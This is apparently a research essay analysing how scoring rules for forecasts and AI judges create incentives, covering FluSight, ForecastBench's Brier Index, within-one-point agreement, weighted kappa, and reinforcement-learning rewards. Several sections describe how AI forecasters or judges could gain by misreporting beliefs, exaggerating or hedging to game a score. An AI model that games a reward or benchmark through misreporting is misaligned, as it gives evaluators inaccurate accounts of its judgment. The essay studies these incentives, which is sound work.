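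The two sides mostly agree about manipulation. Bracher strongly doubts that anyone consciously gamed the score. He worries about the unintended hedging described earlier, which can arise when teams tune their models on past seasons' scores. At least one leading team avoided this. CDC ranked the system of Brooks and colleagues as the most accurate of the 14 submissions in 2015–16, when the multibin score alone decided the result. But the team reports using the ordinary log score to weight the system's models, partly because it is proper.

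The stable ranking is harder to interpret, because if nobody hedged, the two scores should agree on who forecast best, since both then measure much the same thing. The comparison can't show how the ranking would change if one team started to hedge and the others didn't. Bracher's table is more relevant to that question, although his averages aren't directly comparable with those in the reply, which cover several seasons and regions as well as the whole country.

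By then, researchers had also used the score outside the contest. Bracher lists a dozen scientific papers that used it, including one on Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

### What FluSight used next

Starting in the 2019–20 season, CDC stopped giving credit for probability placed on neighbouring bins, so a team's score depended only on the probability it gave to the bin containing the outcome. Turtle, Riley and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units*, attribute the change to Bracher's letter and the reply.

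Even this differed slightly from the ordinary log score. *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* gives the formula as the logarithm of that probability or −10, whichever is higher. Without such a floor, a team that gave zero probability to an outcome that occurred would average minus infinity for the season. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, which Bracher and Reich later wrote with two colleagues, notes that cutting scores off at −10 also makes the rule improper.

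The incentive from the floor is tiny, however. Because the score can't go below −10, a forecaster does slightly better by moving a bin's probability elsewhere if she thinks its chance is less than about 1 in 8,000. She gains at most about 0.00005 per bin, so even 100 such bins would add less than 0.005, compared with the 0.03 to 0.11 that Bracher found for the neighbouring bins.

Another of CDC's earlier rules could have mattered more. It gave −10 to any forecast whose probabilities added up to more than 1.1, a limit presumably set above 1 to allow for rounding. Unless the software rescaled the probabilities before scoring them, a team could have multiplied its whole forecast by 1.1 and gained $\ln(1.1)$, or about 0.095, on nearly every target. That is almost as much as the largest gain in Bracher's test, and it requires no optimisation. Strict propriety doesn't rule this out, because it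 applies only to forecasts whose probabilities add up to 1.

FluSight resumed after a year without a contest and asked for forecasts of hospital admissions. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) graded them with the weighted interval score, which combines penalties on several ranges like those described for single numbers. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* also used a version of this score and describes the underlying score as proper.

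### The Brier Index

Rescaling a score can cause trouble even when it gives no credit for near misses. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. In 2026 it replaced the Brier score as its headline number with the Brier Index:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1 - \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right) \times 100\%.$$

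Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can interpret a Brier score such as 0.086, the superforecasters' result at the time. The square root undoes the squaring of the errors, and the subtraction makes higher scores better. On the new scale, perfect foresight earns 100%, and always answering 50% earns 50%. The superforecasters had 70.6%, and the best language models had 67.9%. These percentages aren't the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the correct side of 50% every time, but has an index of only 51%.

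The transformation always turns a lower Brier score into a higher index. The original post concluded from this that the index, like the Brier score, was strictly proper. Two readers, Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti, pointed out that this doesn't follow, and Kučinskas and colleagues corrected the claim in an addendum on 5 March 2026.

A rescaling that preserves order, such as a square root, keeps the better of two known results better. But before the event, a forecaster compares averages over several possible results, and a square root changes how much the good and bad results count in those averages. Only a rescaling that multiplies the score by a fixed positive number and adds another fixed number is sure to preserve propriety.

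On a single question, the square root of the squared error is the absolute error, so the index has the same flaw as the rain client's formula at the start. If the forecaster who believes rain is 70% likely raises her report from 0.7 to 1, her Brier score improves by 0.09 if it rains and worsens by 0.51 if it doesn't, so she should expect a worse score. With the square root, the same change improves her score by 0.3 if it rains and worsens it by 0.3 if it doesn't. Since she thinks rain is more likely than not, she should now expect to gain by exaggerating.

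The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, because the index takes the square root of the average Brier score across all questions. With many independent questions, that average is nearly certain to be close to its expected value, so minimising the expected Brier score comes very close to maximising the expected index. The code for the addendum's graph, which simas-fri (2026) posted, calculates the expected index for 1, 10 and 30 independent questions, each with a 70% chance of a yes. Its formula gives these results for a forecaster who gives the same report for every question.

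| Number of questions | Best report | Gain in expected index over reporting 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 points |
| 10 | 0.724 | 0.06 points |
| 30 | 0.707 | 0.005 points |

For larger numbers of questions, the best report is approximately $q + (q - \tfrac12)/n$, where $q$ is the belief and $n$ is the number of questions, so it is slightly further from 50% than the belief. With 300 questions and a belief of 0.7, the best report would be about 0.7007. ForecastBench evaluates each model on hundreds of questions, so the incentive to misreport would be negligible if the questions were all independent.

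The benchmark's questions aren't independent, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledge, although they designed it to cover many subjects and time horizons. The best report depends on how many separate uncertainties the questions contain. If 300 questions came in 30 groups, and all the questions in a group were certain to have the same answer, the best report would be the same as for 30 independent questions, which is still close to honest. But if all 300 depended on one election, the best report would be to claim certainty, as it is for a single question.

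### Why the ForecastBench ranking didn't change

ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so systems rank in the same order on its index as on the average Brier score, however the questions turn out. The S-shaped curve in *WorldCupArena* likewise preserved the order of its averages. A developer who cares only about a system's leaderboard position therefore has the same incentives under either number. The small incentive to exaggerate affects only someone who wants to maximize the expected value of the index itself.

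Taking the square root for each question separately would have had a different effect. Suppose one system answers 0.7 to ten questions, another answers 1 to all ten, and seven resolve yes.

| System | Brier score | Index after averaging | Average of ten separate indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7 | 0.21 | 54.2% | 58% |
| Always 1 | 0.30 | 45.2% | 70% |

In the last column, the system that reports certainty wins by 12 points. Ranking by that column is equivalent to ranking by average absolute error. Adding more questions doesn't help, because exaggeration improves the expected score on each question separately. A benchmark that reports a "Brier Index" therefore has to specify whether it takes the square root before or after averaging.

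Even a rescaling that preserves the ranking can change other conclusions. Kučinskas and colleagues extended a straight line through the best models' past results to estimate when the models would match the superforecasters. The estimate was March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the index, because the rescaling turns a straight trend into a curve. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had already caught up, though others disputed this. *The copier line* describes one objection, that a model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

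The order of averaging and rescaling may also affect FluSight's newer measure. For 2023–24, CDC compared the geometric mean of each model's interval scores with that of a simple baseline, partly to allow comparisons between models that hadn't submitted every forecast. A geometric mean averages the logarithms of the scores, so it rescales them before averaging. Suppose one report is sure to get a penalty of 0.2, while a riskier one is equally likely to get 0.05 or 0.5. The riskier report has a worse ordinary average, 0.275, but a better geometric mean, about 0.16. If CDC takes the geometric mean over individual forecasts, as its description suggests, a team could gain by submitting forecasts that are riskier than its actual beliefs, even though the score for each forecast is proper.

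## What do "within one point" measures reward in AI judges?

Researchers use language models, known as AI judges, to grade written forecasts and to rate essays, summaries, chatbot replies and medical drawings on scales such as 1 to 5. To check a judge, they have people rate some of the same items and compare the two sets of ratings. Exact agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the human gave the same rating. Because people often differ from each other by a point, many researchers also report the share of items on which the two ratings are within one point. A compromise measure gives full credit for the same rating and half credit for an adjacent one.

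To work out the incentives, we can treat the human rating as the outcome and the judge's rating as a single-answer forecast of it. Suppose an essay is brilliant but partly off topic, and the judge gives a 45% probability to a human rating of 5, 20% to a 4 and 35% to a 3.

| Judge's rating | Exact agreement | Within one point | Half credit for adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 65% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 20% | 100% | 0.60 |
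| 3 | 35% | 55% | 0.45 |

Under exact agreement, the best report is 5, the most likely rating. Under the other two measures, the best report is 4, even though it is the least likely of the three ratings, because it is next to both of the others. If an adjacent rating earns a fraction $c$ of full credit, a 5 earns $0.45 + 0.2c$ on average and a 4 earns $0.2 + 0.8c$, so 4 is the best report when $c$ is above about 0.42.

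Answering 4 is a misreport if the prompt asks for the rating a human is most likely to give. Most prompts just ask for a score under a rubric, so whether 4 is a misreport is as unclear as it was for "predict the score" in football.

Under the within-one measure, a judge never has a reason to use either end of the scale. A 4 counts as right if the human gives 3, 4 or 5, while a 5 counts only if the human gives 4 or 5, so 4 always does at least as well and does better if there is any chance of a 3. A judge that knew every human rating in advance could answer 2 for everything from 1 to 3 and 4 for the rest, and still agree perfectly within one point. Half credit is less extreme, because it makes 5 the best report when a 5 is likelier than a 4 and a 3 combined.

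### What a judge earns by always answering 3

If human ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, a judge that always answers 3 agrees exactly 20% of the time and is within one point 60% of the time. Its average score is 0.40 if answers that are one point off get half credit. A judge that guesses at random is within one point 52% of the time. The constant judge does better when human ratings bunch in the middle. If 10% of items get a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, it is within one point on 80% of them.

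A judge that always gives the same verdict also passes any test of consistency, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The seven judges they tested kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits that shouldn't have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have.

There is still a good case for tolerance. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) describes the "probability of agreement", the chance that two measurements differ by no more than a chosen amount. The within-one measure is a special case of this. Engineers and clinicians use the probability of agreement to decide whether one instrument can replace another. The chosen amount should be too small to matter in practice, and Vallejos advises checking how the result changes with other amounts. On a five-point scale, one point either way can cover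 three of the five ratings, which is hard to call negligible.

Within-one-point agreement is safer to use alongside other measures. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares an AI judge with five experts on 135 examples, using a five-level scale. The judge matched the experts' combined rating exactly 66.7% of the time and came within one level 98.5% of the time. The paper argues that exact agreement understates how good the judge is because it treats small and large misses the same. The judge's weighted kappa was 0.84, within the range for pairs of experts. A constant judge scores zero on weighted kappa, so this judge couldn't have reached 0.84 merely by staying near the middle of the scale.

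### The clock-drawing audit

In the Clock Drawing Test, a patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Low scores can indicate cognitive impairment. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (May 2026), Zhang, Elluri and colleagues used 597 drawings from a US study of older people to test four language models that accept images. They took 100 drawings at each score from 1 to 5 and all 97 available at 0. The models received each drawing with a description of the six score levels but no scored examples. For comparison, the team trained image models on other human-scored drawings from the same study.

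The table gives some of the results. The bottom row, for a judge that ignores the drawing, is calculated from the distribution of scores. The last column is the share of drawings with a human score of 4 or 5 that the judge also scored 4 or 5.

| Judge | Average error | Within one point | High scores kept high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained image model | 0.52 | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 92% | 81% |
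| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 89% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.87 | 81% | 31% |
| Weakest trained image model | 1.46 | 61% | 19% |
| Always 3 | 1.49 | 50% | 0% |

GPT-5 matched the best trained model on the "within one point" measure, although its average error was larger. The published error figures imply that GPT-5 agreed exactly on roughly 43% of drawings and the trained model on roughly 58%. Half credit for ratings one point off would have put the trained model ahead, by about 0.75 to 0.67.

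Many of GPT-5's near misses were at the ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have scored 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100. GPT-5 also tended toward the middle of the scale when it scored 386 drawings from a separate group of patients in Thailand.

Agreement within one point changed little even when GPT-5's ability to recognise the top score changed a lot. When Zhang and colleagues added 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each level, the share of 5s that GPT-5 recognised rose from 22% to 52%, but its agreement within one point rose only from 92% to 94%. When they instead removed the medical language from the prompt, GPT-5 recognised just 5% of the 5s, but its agreement within one point was still 87%.

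Errors at the ends of the scale may do less harm than errors at the screening cutoff. The audit counts a score of 3 or less as a sign of impairment, so scoring a 5 as a 4 or a 0 as a 1 doesn't change the screening result. Scoring a 4 as a 3 does, yet the within-one measure still counts it as agreement. GPT-5.4 was only three percentage points behind GPT-5 on agreement within one point, but it flagged 55% of the drawings with high human scores as impaired, compared with 19% for GPT-5. At least 40 of GPT-5.4's false alarms must have been 4s scored as 3s, because it made too few larger errors to account for them all.

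Zhang and colleagues suggest that the clustering comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models to give answers that people prefer. Human raters tend to avoid extreme ratings, and models may pick up the habit from them. The audit didn't test this hypothesis. It also doesn't show that the within-one measure caused the clustering. The prompts didn't mention the measure, the researchers applied it only afterwards, and they didn't compare models trained or selected under different measures. The ratings look like those of a judge maximising agreement within one point, but other processes could produce them.

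One such process is plain uncertainty. A judge can't score a drawing above 5 or below 0, so every mistake at the ends of the scale goes inward. GPT-5 erred toward the centre on 34.0% of drawings, compared with 25.6% for the best trained model, but it also made more errors overall. By the estimates of exact agreement above, about six in ten of each system's errors went toward the centre. Zhang and colleagues point out that GPT-5 did use the top score, giving a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, and they conclude that its perception wasn't the problem. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one, and a judge that couldn't tell a 4 from a 5 would produce much the same numbers. Their argument is stronger at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved it and to just two of those that deserved a 1.

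### When one rating is far more common than the rest

A judge that always gives the same score can do well even when only exact agreement counts. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (November 2026) had two open-weight models rate 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For fluency, the median of three experts' ratings was 5 on 86% of the summaries, so a judge that always answered 5 would have matched the median that often. Google's Gemma 3 matched it on 13% of summaries and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on 25%.

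Unlike the constant judge, the two models nonetheless tended to score better summaries above worse ones. Before rounding, their scores had a modest positive rank correlation with the experts' (0.25 and 0.30, where 1 means the same order). But the models scored much more harshly than the experts. The rubric may have contributed to this harshness, because it required judges to mark down formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lower case.

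Haldar and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the experts' ratings from the judge models' internal activity. On fluency, the classifiers agreed with the experts far better than the judges' stated ratings did. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the classifiers scored 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen, while the stated ratings scored −0.42 and −0.11. This gap is weak grounds for calling the stated ratings misreports, because the classifiers were trained on expert ratings and could learn the experts' generous use of the scale, which nobody had shown the judges.

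The way researchers extract a rating can also change it. Haldar and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, and rounded the result. For the essay at the start, 5 is the most likely rating but the average is 4.1, so this procedure returns a 4 even if the judge has no incentive to avoid the top rating.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared two ways of getting a rating from a judge's probabilities, taking the most likely rating and rounding the average. They tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, two models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers, on seven sets of human ratings. If a judge's probabilities are accurate, its most likely rating should match the human rating exactly most often. But for Jev, the rounded average did significantly better on four of the seven sets and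 never significantly worse. For the Decider, it did better on two and worse on two. Rao and Callison-Burch also put the question differently in the two versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the probabilities were read.

The human ratings may explain part of the result. Rao and Callison-Burch averaged several people's ratings and rounded, which makes extreme labels rarer. An honest forecast of such an average should use the ends of the scale less than an honest forecast of one person's rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) raises the related fairness problem that studies often score AI judges against smoothed averages but score the humans used for comparison against noisy individual ratings.

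A constant rating was hard to beat here as well. On a set of replies by AI assistants, it exactly matched human ratings 60.0% of the time, more often than either version of Jev or any of the three language models in the main comparison, whose results ranged from 39.2% to 54.6%. The Decider reached 63.1%, but its training data included human ratings from the same collection. Jev and the three language models mostly rated work lower than people did, rather than clustering in the middle. On a set of learner essays, 36.3% of human ratings were 4 or 5, but none of those judges gave such ratings more than 4.2% of the time.

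### Weighted kappa gives a constant judge nothing

Quadratic weighted kappa is the usual remedy. It compares the judge's errors with those it would make if someone shuffled its ratings among the items:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference}}{\text{average squared difference after shuffling}}.$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. A judge that always gives the same rating gets a kappa of 0, because shuffling its ratings changes nothing and the fraction is therefore 1. This holds for any repeated rating, as long as the human ratings vary. The formula still penalizes near misses less than distant ones, because it squares the differences.

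The fraction also creates a new incentive. Write $Y$ for the human rating and $R$ for the judge's, with averages $\mu_Y$ and $\mu_R$. The average squared difference between them is

$$\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(R) + (\mu_Y - \mu_R)^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y, R).$$

The covariance measures how far the two ratings rise and fall together. Shuffling removes that last term and leaves the rest alone, so

$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(Y, R)}{\text{Var}(Y) + \text{Var}(R) + (\mu_Y - \mu_R)^2}.$$

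This is also the formula for the concordance correlation coefficient, which statisticians use to compare measuring instruments. Vaughn and Justice (2015) rewrote kappa in an equivalent form in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*. They later retracted the paper because of errors, according to *A simple squared-error reformulation for ordinal classification* (2016), but the step used here depends only on the algebra above.

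Suppose the judge's beliefs are accurate, and let $M$ be the rating it expects a human to give each item. For the essay above, $M$ is 4.1. Three steps give the ratings that maximise kappa.

1. The judge should make its average rating equal the human average, $\mu$. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't affect the covariance or the variances, and matching the averages removes the penalty $(\mu_Y - \mu_R)^2$.
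2. For any given spread of ratings, the covariance is largest when $R$ rises and falls in exact proportion to $M$. Writing SD for the standard deviation, the covariance is then $\text{SD}(M)\,\text{SD}(R)$.
3. That leaves the spread to choose. Kappa is now $2\,\text{SD}(M)\,\text{SD}(R)$ divided by $\text{SD}(Y)^2 + \text{SD}(R)^2$, which is largest when $\text{SD}(R) = \text{SD}(Y)$.

The judge should therefore make its ratings as spread out as the human ones:

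$$R = \mu + \frac{\text{SD}(Y)}{\text{SD}(M)}\,(M - \mu).$$

*Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient* (Kim, Luta and colleagues, 2023) gives the same result for the concordance coefficient. Unless the judge predicts every human rating perfectly, its expected ratings vary less than the actual ones, so the ratio is greater than 1 and the best report exaggerates how far each item is from average.

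For example, suppose the judge's belief for half the essays in a test is the one from the start of this section, and its belief for the other half is the mirror image, with 45% on 1, 20% on 2 and 35% on 3. The human ratings average 3, and the judge's expected rating is 4.1 for the better essays and 1.9 for the worse ones. The standard deviation is 1.41 for the human ratings and 1.10 for the expected ratings, so the judge should multiply each expected rating's distance from 3 by 1.29.

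| Ratings for better and worse essays | Average squared error | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 4.1 and 1.9 (expected ratings) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 4.41 and 1.59 (stretched) | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 5 and 1 | 1.60 | 0.73 |

Stretching the ratings raises kappa but makes them less accurate. A judge limited to whole numbers gets the same kappa for 5 and 1 as for 4 and 2, even though 5 and 1 have twice the squared error. Kappa compares the judge's errors with the errors it would make if its ratings were shuffled. Spreading the ratings out makes the shuffled errors larger, so the real errors look smaller by comparison. The judge's own ratings therefore help to set the scale for errors, much as the outcome did in FutureWorld's scoring of numbers.

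The less a judge can tell about the work, the more it gains by exaggerating. If its expected ratings have half the spread of the human ratings, it maximises kappa by doubling each one's distance from the average. Its squared error is then the same as if it had given every item the average rating. If it can tell even less about the work, the ratings that maximise kappa are less accurate than giving every item the average.

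Matching the spread of human ratings can be worth losing some accuracy. Kim and colleagues apply the idea to converting readings between two eye scanners, where the converted readings should behave like the originals. A school might want an AI judge to award top marks as often as its teachers do. But if the judge is asked for the rating a teacher would give on average, grading its answers by kappa rewards misreports.

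It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. In the clock-drawing audit, the team picked the final version of the best trained model by quadratic weighted kappa, and that model used the ends of the scale more than the language models did. But another trained model, which they picked by average error, also followed the spread of the human scores closely. Training on human scores could explain both results.

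Kappa also depends on which items are in the test, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) warns. If a researcher removed the worse essays from the example, the judge's expected score would be 4.1 for every remaining essay. It would give them all the same rating, so its kappa would fall to zero even though it rated each essay as well as before.

*Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (2012) also shows that agreement on the middle rating can have no effect on kappa. When the human ratings average 3, an essay that both the judge and the human rate 3 adds nothing to the numerator or denominator of the kappa formula. The judge's kappa is therefore the same whether they agree on ten such essays or a thousand. The paper recommends linear weights, which use the difference between ratings instead of its square.

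Linear weights also give a constant judge zero, but they don't remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the two-essay example, answering 4 and 2 differs from the human ratings by 0.8 on average, and answering 5 and 1 differs by 0.9. After shuffling, the average differences are 1.45 and 2. Linear kappa is therefore 0.45 for 4 and 2 and 0.55 for 5 and 1, so the judge scores higher with the less accurate ratings.

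## Do AI systems adapt to the rubric, and does it change who ranks first?

The incentives described so far matter only if AI systems adapt to them. A model that knows the scoring rule can work out which report should score best. Developers can keep the prompts and methods of combining answers that score best. Training can use the score as a reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely even if the model doesn't know the formula. The evidence is clearest for training and weakest for models reasoning about the rule on their own.

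### When nobody tells the model the rule

Most benchmarks with public prompts leave partial credit out of them. The SoccerArena and OracleProto prompts omit it, and the FutureWorld prompts that Han and colleagues print call for the correct options or a numeric prediction but include neither scoring formula. FutureX published its formulas in 2025, so a model could still have learned them from later training text or a web search.

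On OracleProto's 37 multiple-answer questions, 22 of the 27 configurations (a model with a particular reasoning setting) ticked too few options on average, whereas models padding their answers to collect F1 credit would be expected to tick too many. Ma and colleagues report how many correct options each configuration's average answer missed and how many wrong ones it added, and the difference shows whether its answers were too short or too long. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 0.96 options and added 0.95, so its answers were almost exactly the right length on average. GPT-5.3 Codex on its default setting padded the most, by about half an option, and earned the second-lowest credit.

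This is some evidence against the idea that current models routinely add doubtful options to raise their scores. The test is imperfect, though, because F1 rewards an extra option only if it is likely enough to be correct.

The football evidence is more suggestive. Wang and colleagues report that when the Netherlands played Japan, 12 of the 13 systems in *WorldCupArena* tipped 2–1 and the other tipped 1–0. The match ended 2–2. Of the tips compared in the football section, 2–1 was the best under that benchmark's Scoreline measure in both close matches. But a model that picked the favourite and added a familiar score would have given the same answer. The match is also one of three that Wang and colleagues singled out because every system got the result wrong, so it doesn't show how often the systems tipped 2–1 overall.

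SoccerArena's data would allow a better test, and Schröder and colleagues have released the full World Cup data set. Each forecast includes the expected number of goals for each team and the score reported as most likely. The expected goals are enough to estimate both the most likely score and the tip that earns the most points. In the earlier match with 1.9 and 1.1 expected goals, for example, these were 1–1 and 2–1.

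A tip of 2–1 still wouldn't prove that the model was adapting to the rubric, since it might have misjudged the most likely score. Testing this would require asking for tips on the same matches with and without the rubric in the prompt. If the tips moved from 1–1 to 2–1 only when the prompt included the rubric, the rubric would be the cause.

### Combining answers to suit the score

Developers often ask several models the same question, or ask one model several times, and combine the answers. How they combine them can build the scoring rule into the forecast.

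*Diverse by Reasoning* combined the answers of 25 models to 100 past FutureX questions. For questions whose answer is a set or a ranked list, the method picks the answer that is most similar, on average, to the others, using F1 for sets and a function that FutureX supplies for lists. This comes close to calculating the best report, because an answer's average similarity to the other models' answers is its expected score if one treats those answers as a sample of possible outcomes.

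If three models answer "A", "B" and "A and B", the pair has an F1 of 0.67 with each of the other answers. "A" and "B" each have an F1 of 0.67 with the pair and 0 with each other, for an average of 0.33. The method therefore picks "A and B", the safe answer under F1 even if only one of the two options can be correct. The paper's stated reason for the method is that exact agreement can be too strict for answers of this kind, so there is no sign that anyone meant to exploit the benchmark.

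Combining all 25 models this way scored 0.296 on the FutureX questions, against 0.265 for a single model chosen for its record on separate questions. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, which have no partial credit, combining raised accuracy only from 79% to 80%. If the method suits the score, the gain should be larger under partial credit, as it was here. But the paper doesn't compare the method with exact voting on the same answers, so the gain could also come from the models' errors cancelling out.

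A crowd of three models scored 0.302, slightly better than all 25. I wouldn't read anything into that gap, because the method often leaves several answers tied and the score depends partly on how those ties are broken. For three-group crowds, ties occurred on 81% of decisions in the hardest tier. In a test of 300 arbitrary tie-breaking rules on six related crowds, the resulting score changes had a standard deviation of 0.026, about four times the gap.

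In OracleProto, Ma and colleagues applied exact voting by running every question three times and taking the answer set that at least two runs agreed on. The voted answers scored 1.1 to 7.8 points out of 100 below the average single run in all 27 configurations.

Suppose A and B are correct, and the three runs give "A and B", "A and C" and "A, B and C". Their F1 scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.77. No two answers match, so the vote produces no answer and scores zero. The method in *Diverse by Reasoning* would pick "A, B and C" and score 0.8. Between 5% and 13% of questions had no majority, so part of the loss comes from how Ma and colleagues defined the vote. Voting can also preserve a mistake that a model makes repeatedly.

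A developer who compared these methods using OracleProto's score would drop the exact vote and keep the similarity-based vote. The system would then add uncertain options whenever its runs disagreed about which options were correct.

### Training on the score

One common kind of reinforcement learning has a model answer the same question several times, then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. For example, a model might answer each question in a large set three times, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, when 70% of the questions resolve yes. The table shows how far each answer's reward is above or below the group's average, averaged over the questions.

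| Answer | Reward: minus absolute error | Reward: minus Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.040 | −0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +0.007 |
| 0.8 | +0.040 | −0.003 |

The Brier reward favours an answer of 0.7, while absolute error favours 0.8. Once the model's answers move up, absolute error will favour 0.9, and so on towards 1. This incentive to exaggerate is about six times as strong here as the Brier reward's incentive to be honest.

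FutureWorld avoids this problem by training only on yes/no questions scored with the Brier score, without partial credit. An answer that isn't a valid probability gets the worst possible reward, −1. Han and colleagues trained three small open models for eight days on up to 500 new questions a day, and tested the saved versions on a common set of 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration all generally improved.

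They then tested the trained models on the benchmark's other formats. Over five days, all three scored higher overall than their untrained versions. The training had never used F1 or the curve for numbers, so a rise in partial-credit scores doesn't by itself show that a model has adapted to partial credit. The model may just have become better at finding and weighing evidence.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested how much the choice of reward matters when every candidate is strictly proper. They trained copies of the same open model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 yes/no questions drawn from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, changing only the reward. They then took five forecasts from each trained model on each of 965 new questions.

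Besides the Brier and logarithmic scores, they used the spherical score and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of forecast probabilities. A beta score has a weight for each probability between 0 and 1, which determines how much a small misreport at that probability worsens the expected score. Lower is better throughout the table. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

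| Reward used in training | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 |

The same report is best under all five rewards, but the models trained on them differed. The Beta(8,8) model stayed almost as badly calibrated as the original, probably because of how its reward weights errors. The weights are proportional to $q^7(1-q)^7$, so a small misreport lowers the expected score about 1,300 times as much for a belief of 0.5 as for one of 0.1. Fewer than 30% of the questions resolved yes, so many honest answers must have been low, where this reward barely changes if the answer is slightly worse.

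The smaller gaps in the table are less reliable. Turtel and colleagues trained with each reward once, and when they repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions with three different random seeds, the small differences in overall score depended on the seed. The kind of error differed more consistently, with the Brier-trained model making more use of relevant information and the log-trained model's forecasts showing less random variation. The models' average answer length also ranged from about 360 to 2,700 tokens, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation.

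A 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, adds a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. The model gives an answer and states its confidence $s$ that the answer is right. It earns 1 if it is right and 0 if not, minus the squared error of its confidence. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \left[(s-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (s-p)^2.$$

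The best confidence to report is $p$, which gives an expected score of $p^2$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer to which it assigns a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, and a 40% answer scores 0.16.

Using the logarithmic score for the second part would break this. An answer given with an honest 60% confidence would earn $0.6 - 0.67$, or about −0.07, on average, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would earn exactly 0. The combined reward would therefore favor deliberate nonsense, even though each part looks sensible separately and the logarithmic score is strictly proper. This happens because the model chooses the answer that its confidence describes. That wasn't possible when football benchmarks added a Brier score for match probabilities to the points for a tip.

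Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas training on correctness alone tends to make models overconfident. Rewarding only correctness gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly, so this is fairly close to a test of what happens without an incentive for honesty. Neither they nor Turtel and colleagues trained a model with a formula that rewards false reports, as absolute error does. Turtel and colleagues' results therefore show that the shape of a reward affects a model's forecasts, but not how far an improper reward would distort them.

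### How the bracket decided the AI World Cup

Even if a model adapted to partial credit, its rank might not change. In Shianifar and Faiud's benchmark, points for individual matches had almost no effect on which model won.

The assistants also predicted the final table of each group and the whole knockout bracket. An assistant earns 2 points for each team it correctly places in the round of 32, another 4 for the round of 16, 6 for the quarter-finals, 8 for the semi-finals and 12 for the final. Naming the champion adds 20 points, the runner-up 10, the third-placed team 8 and the fourth 5. Correctly predicting the champion's path from the round of 32 to the title therefore earns 52 points, nearly as much as five exact scores.

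| Assistant | Group matches and tables | Bracket | Total | Rank before bracket | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 502 | 242 | 744 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 525 | 192 | 717 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini | 507 | 192 | 699 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 | 491 | 196 | 687 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 493 | 106 | 599 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 523 | 68 | 591 | 3 | 6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 494 | 74 | 568 | 8 | 7 |
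| Perplexity | 514 | 38 | 552 | 4 | 8 |
| Perplexity Pro | 530 | 0 | 530 | 1 | 9 |
| Grok | 496 | 0 | 496 | 7 | 10 |

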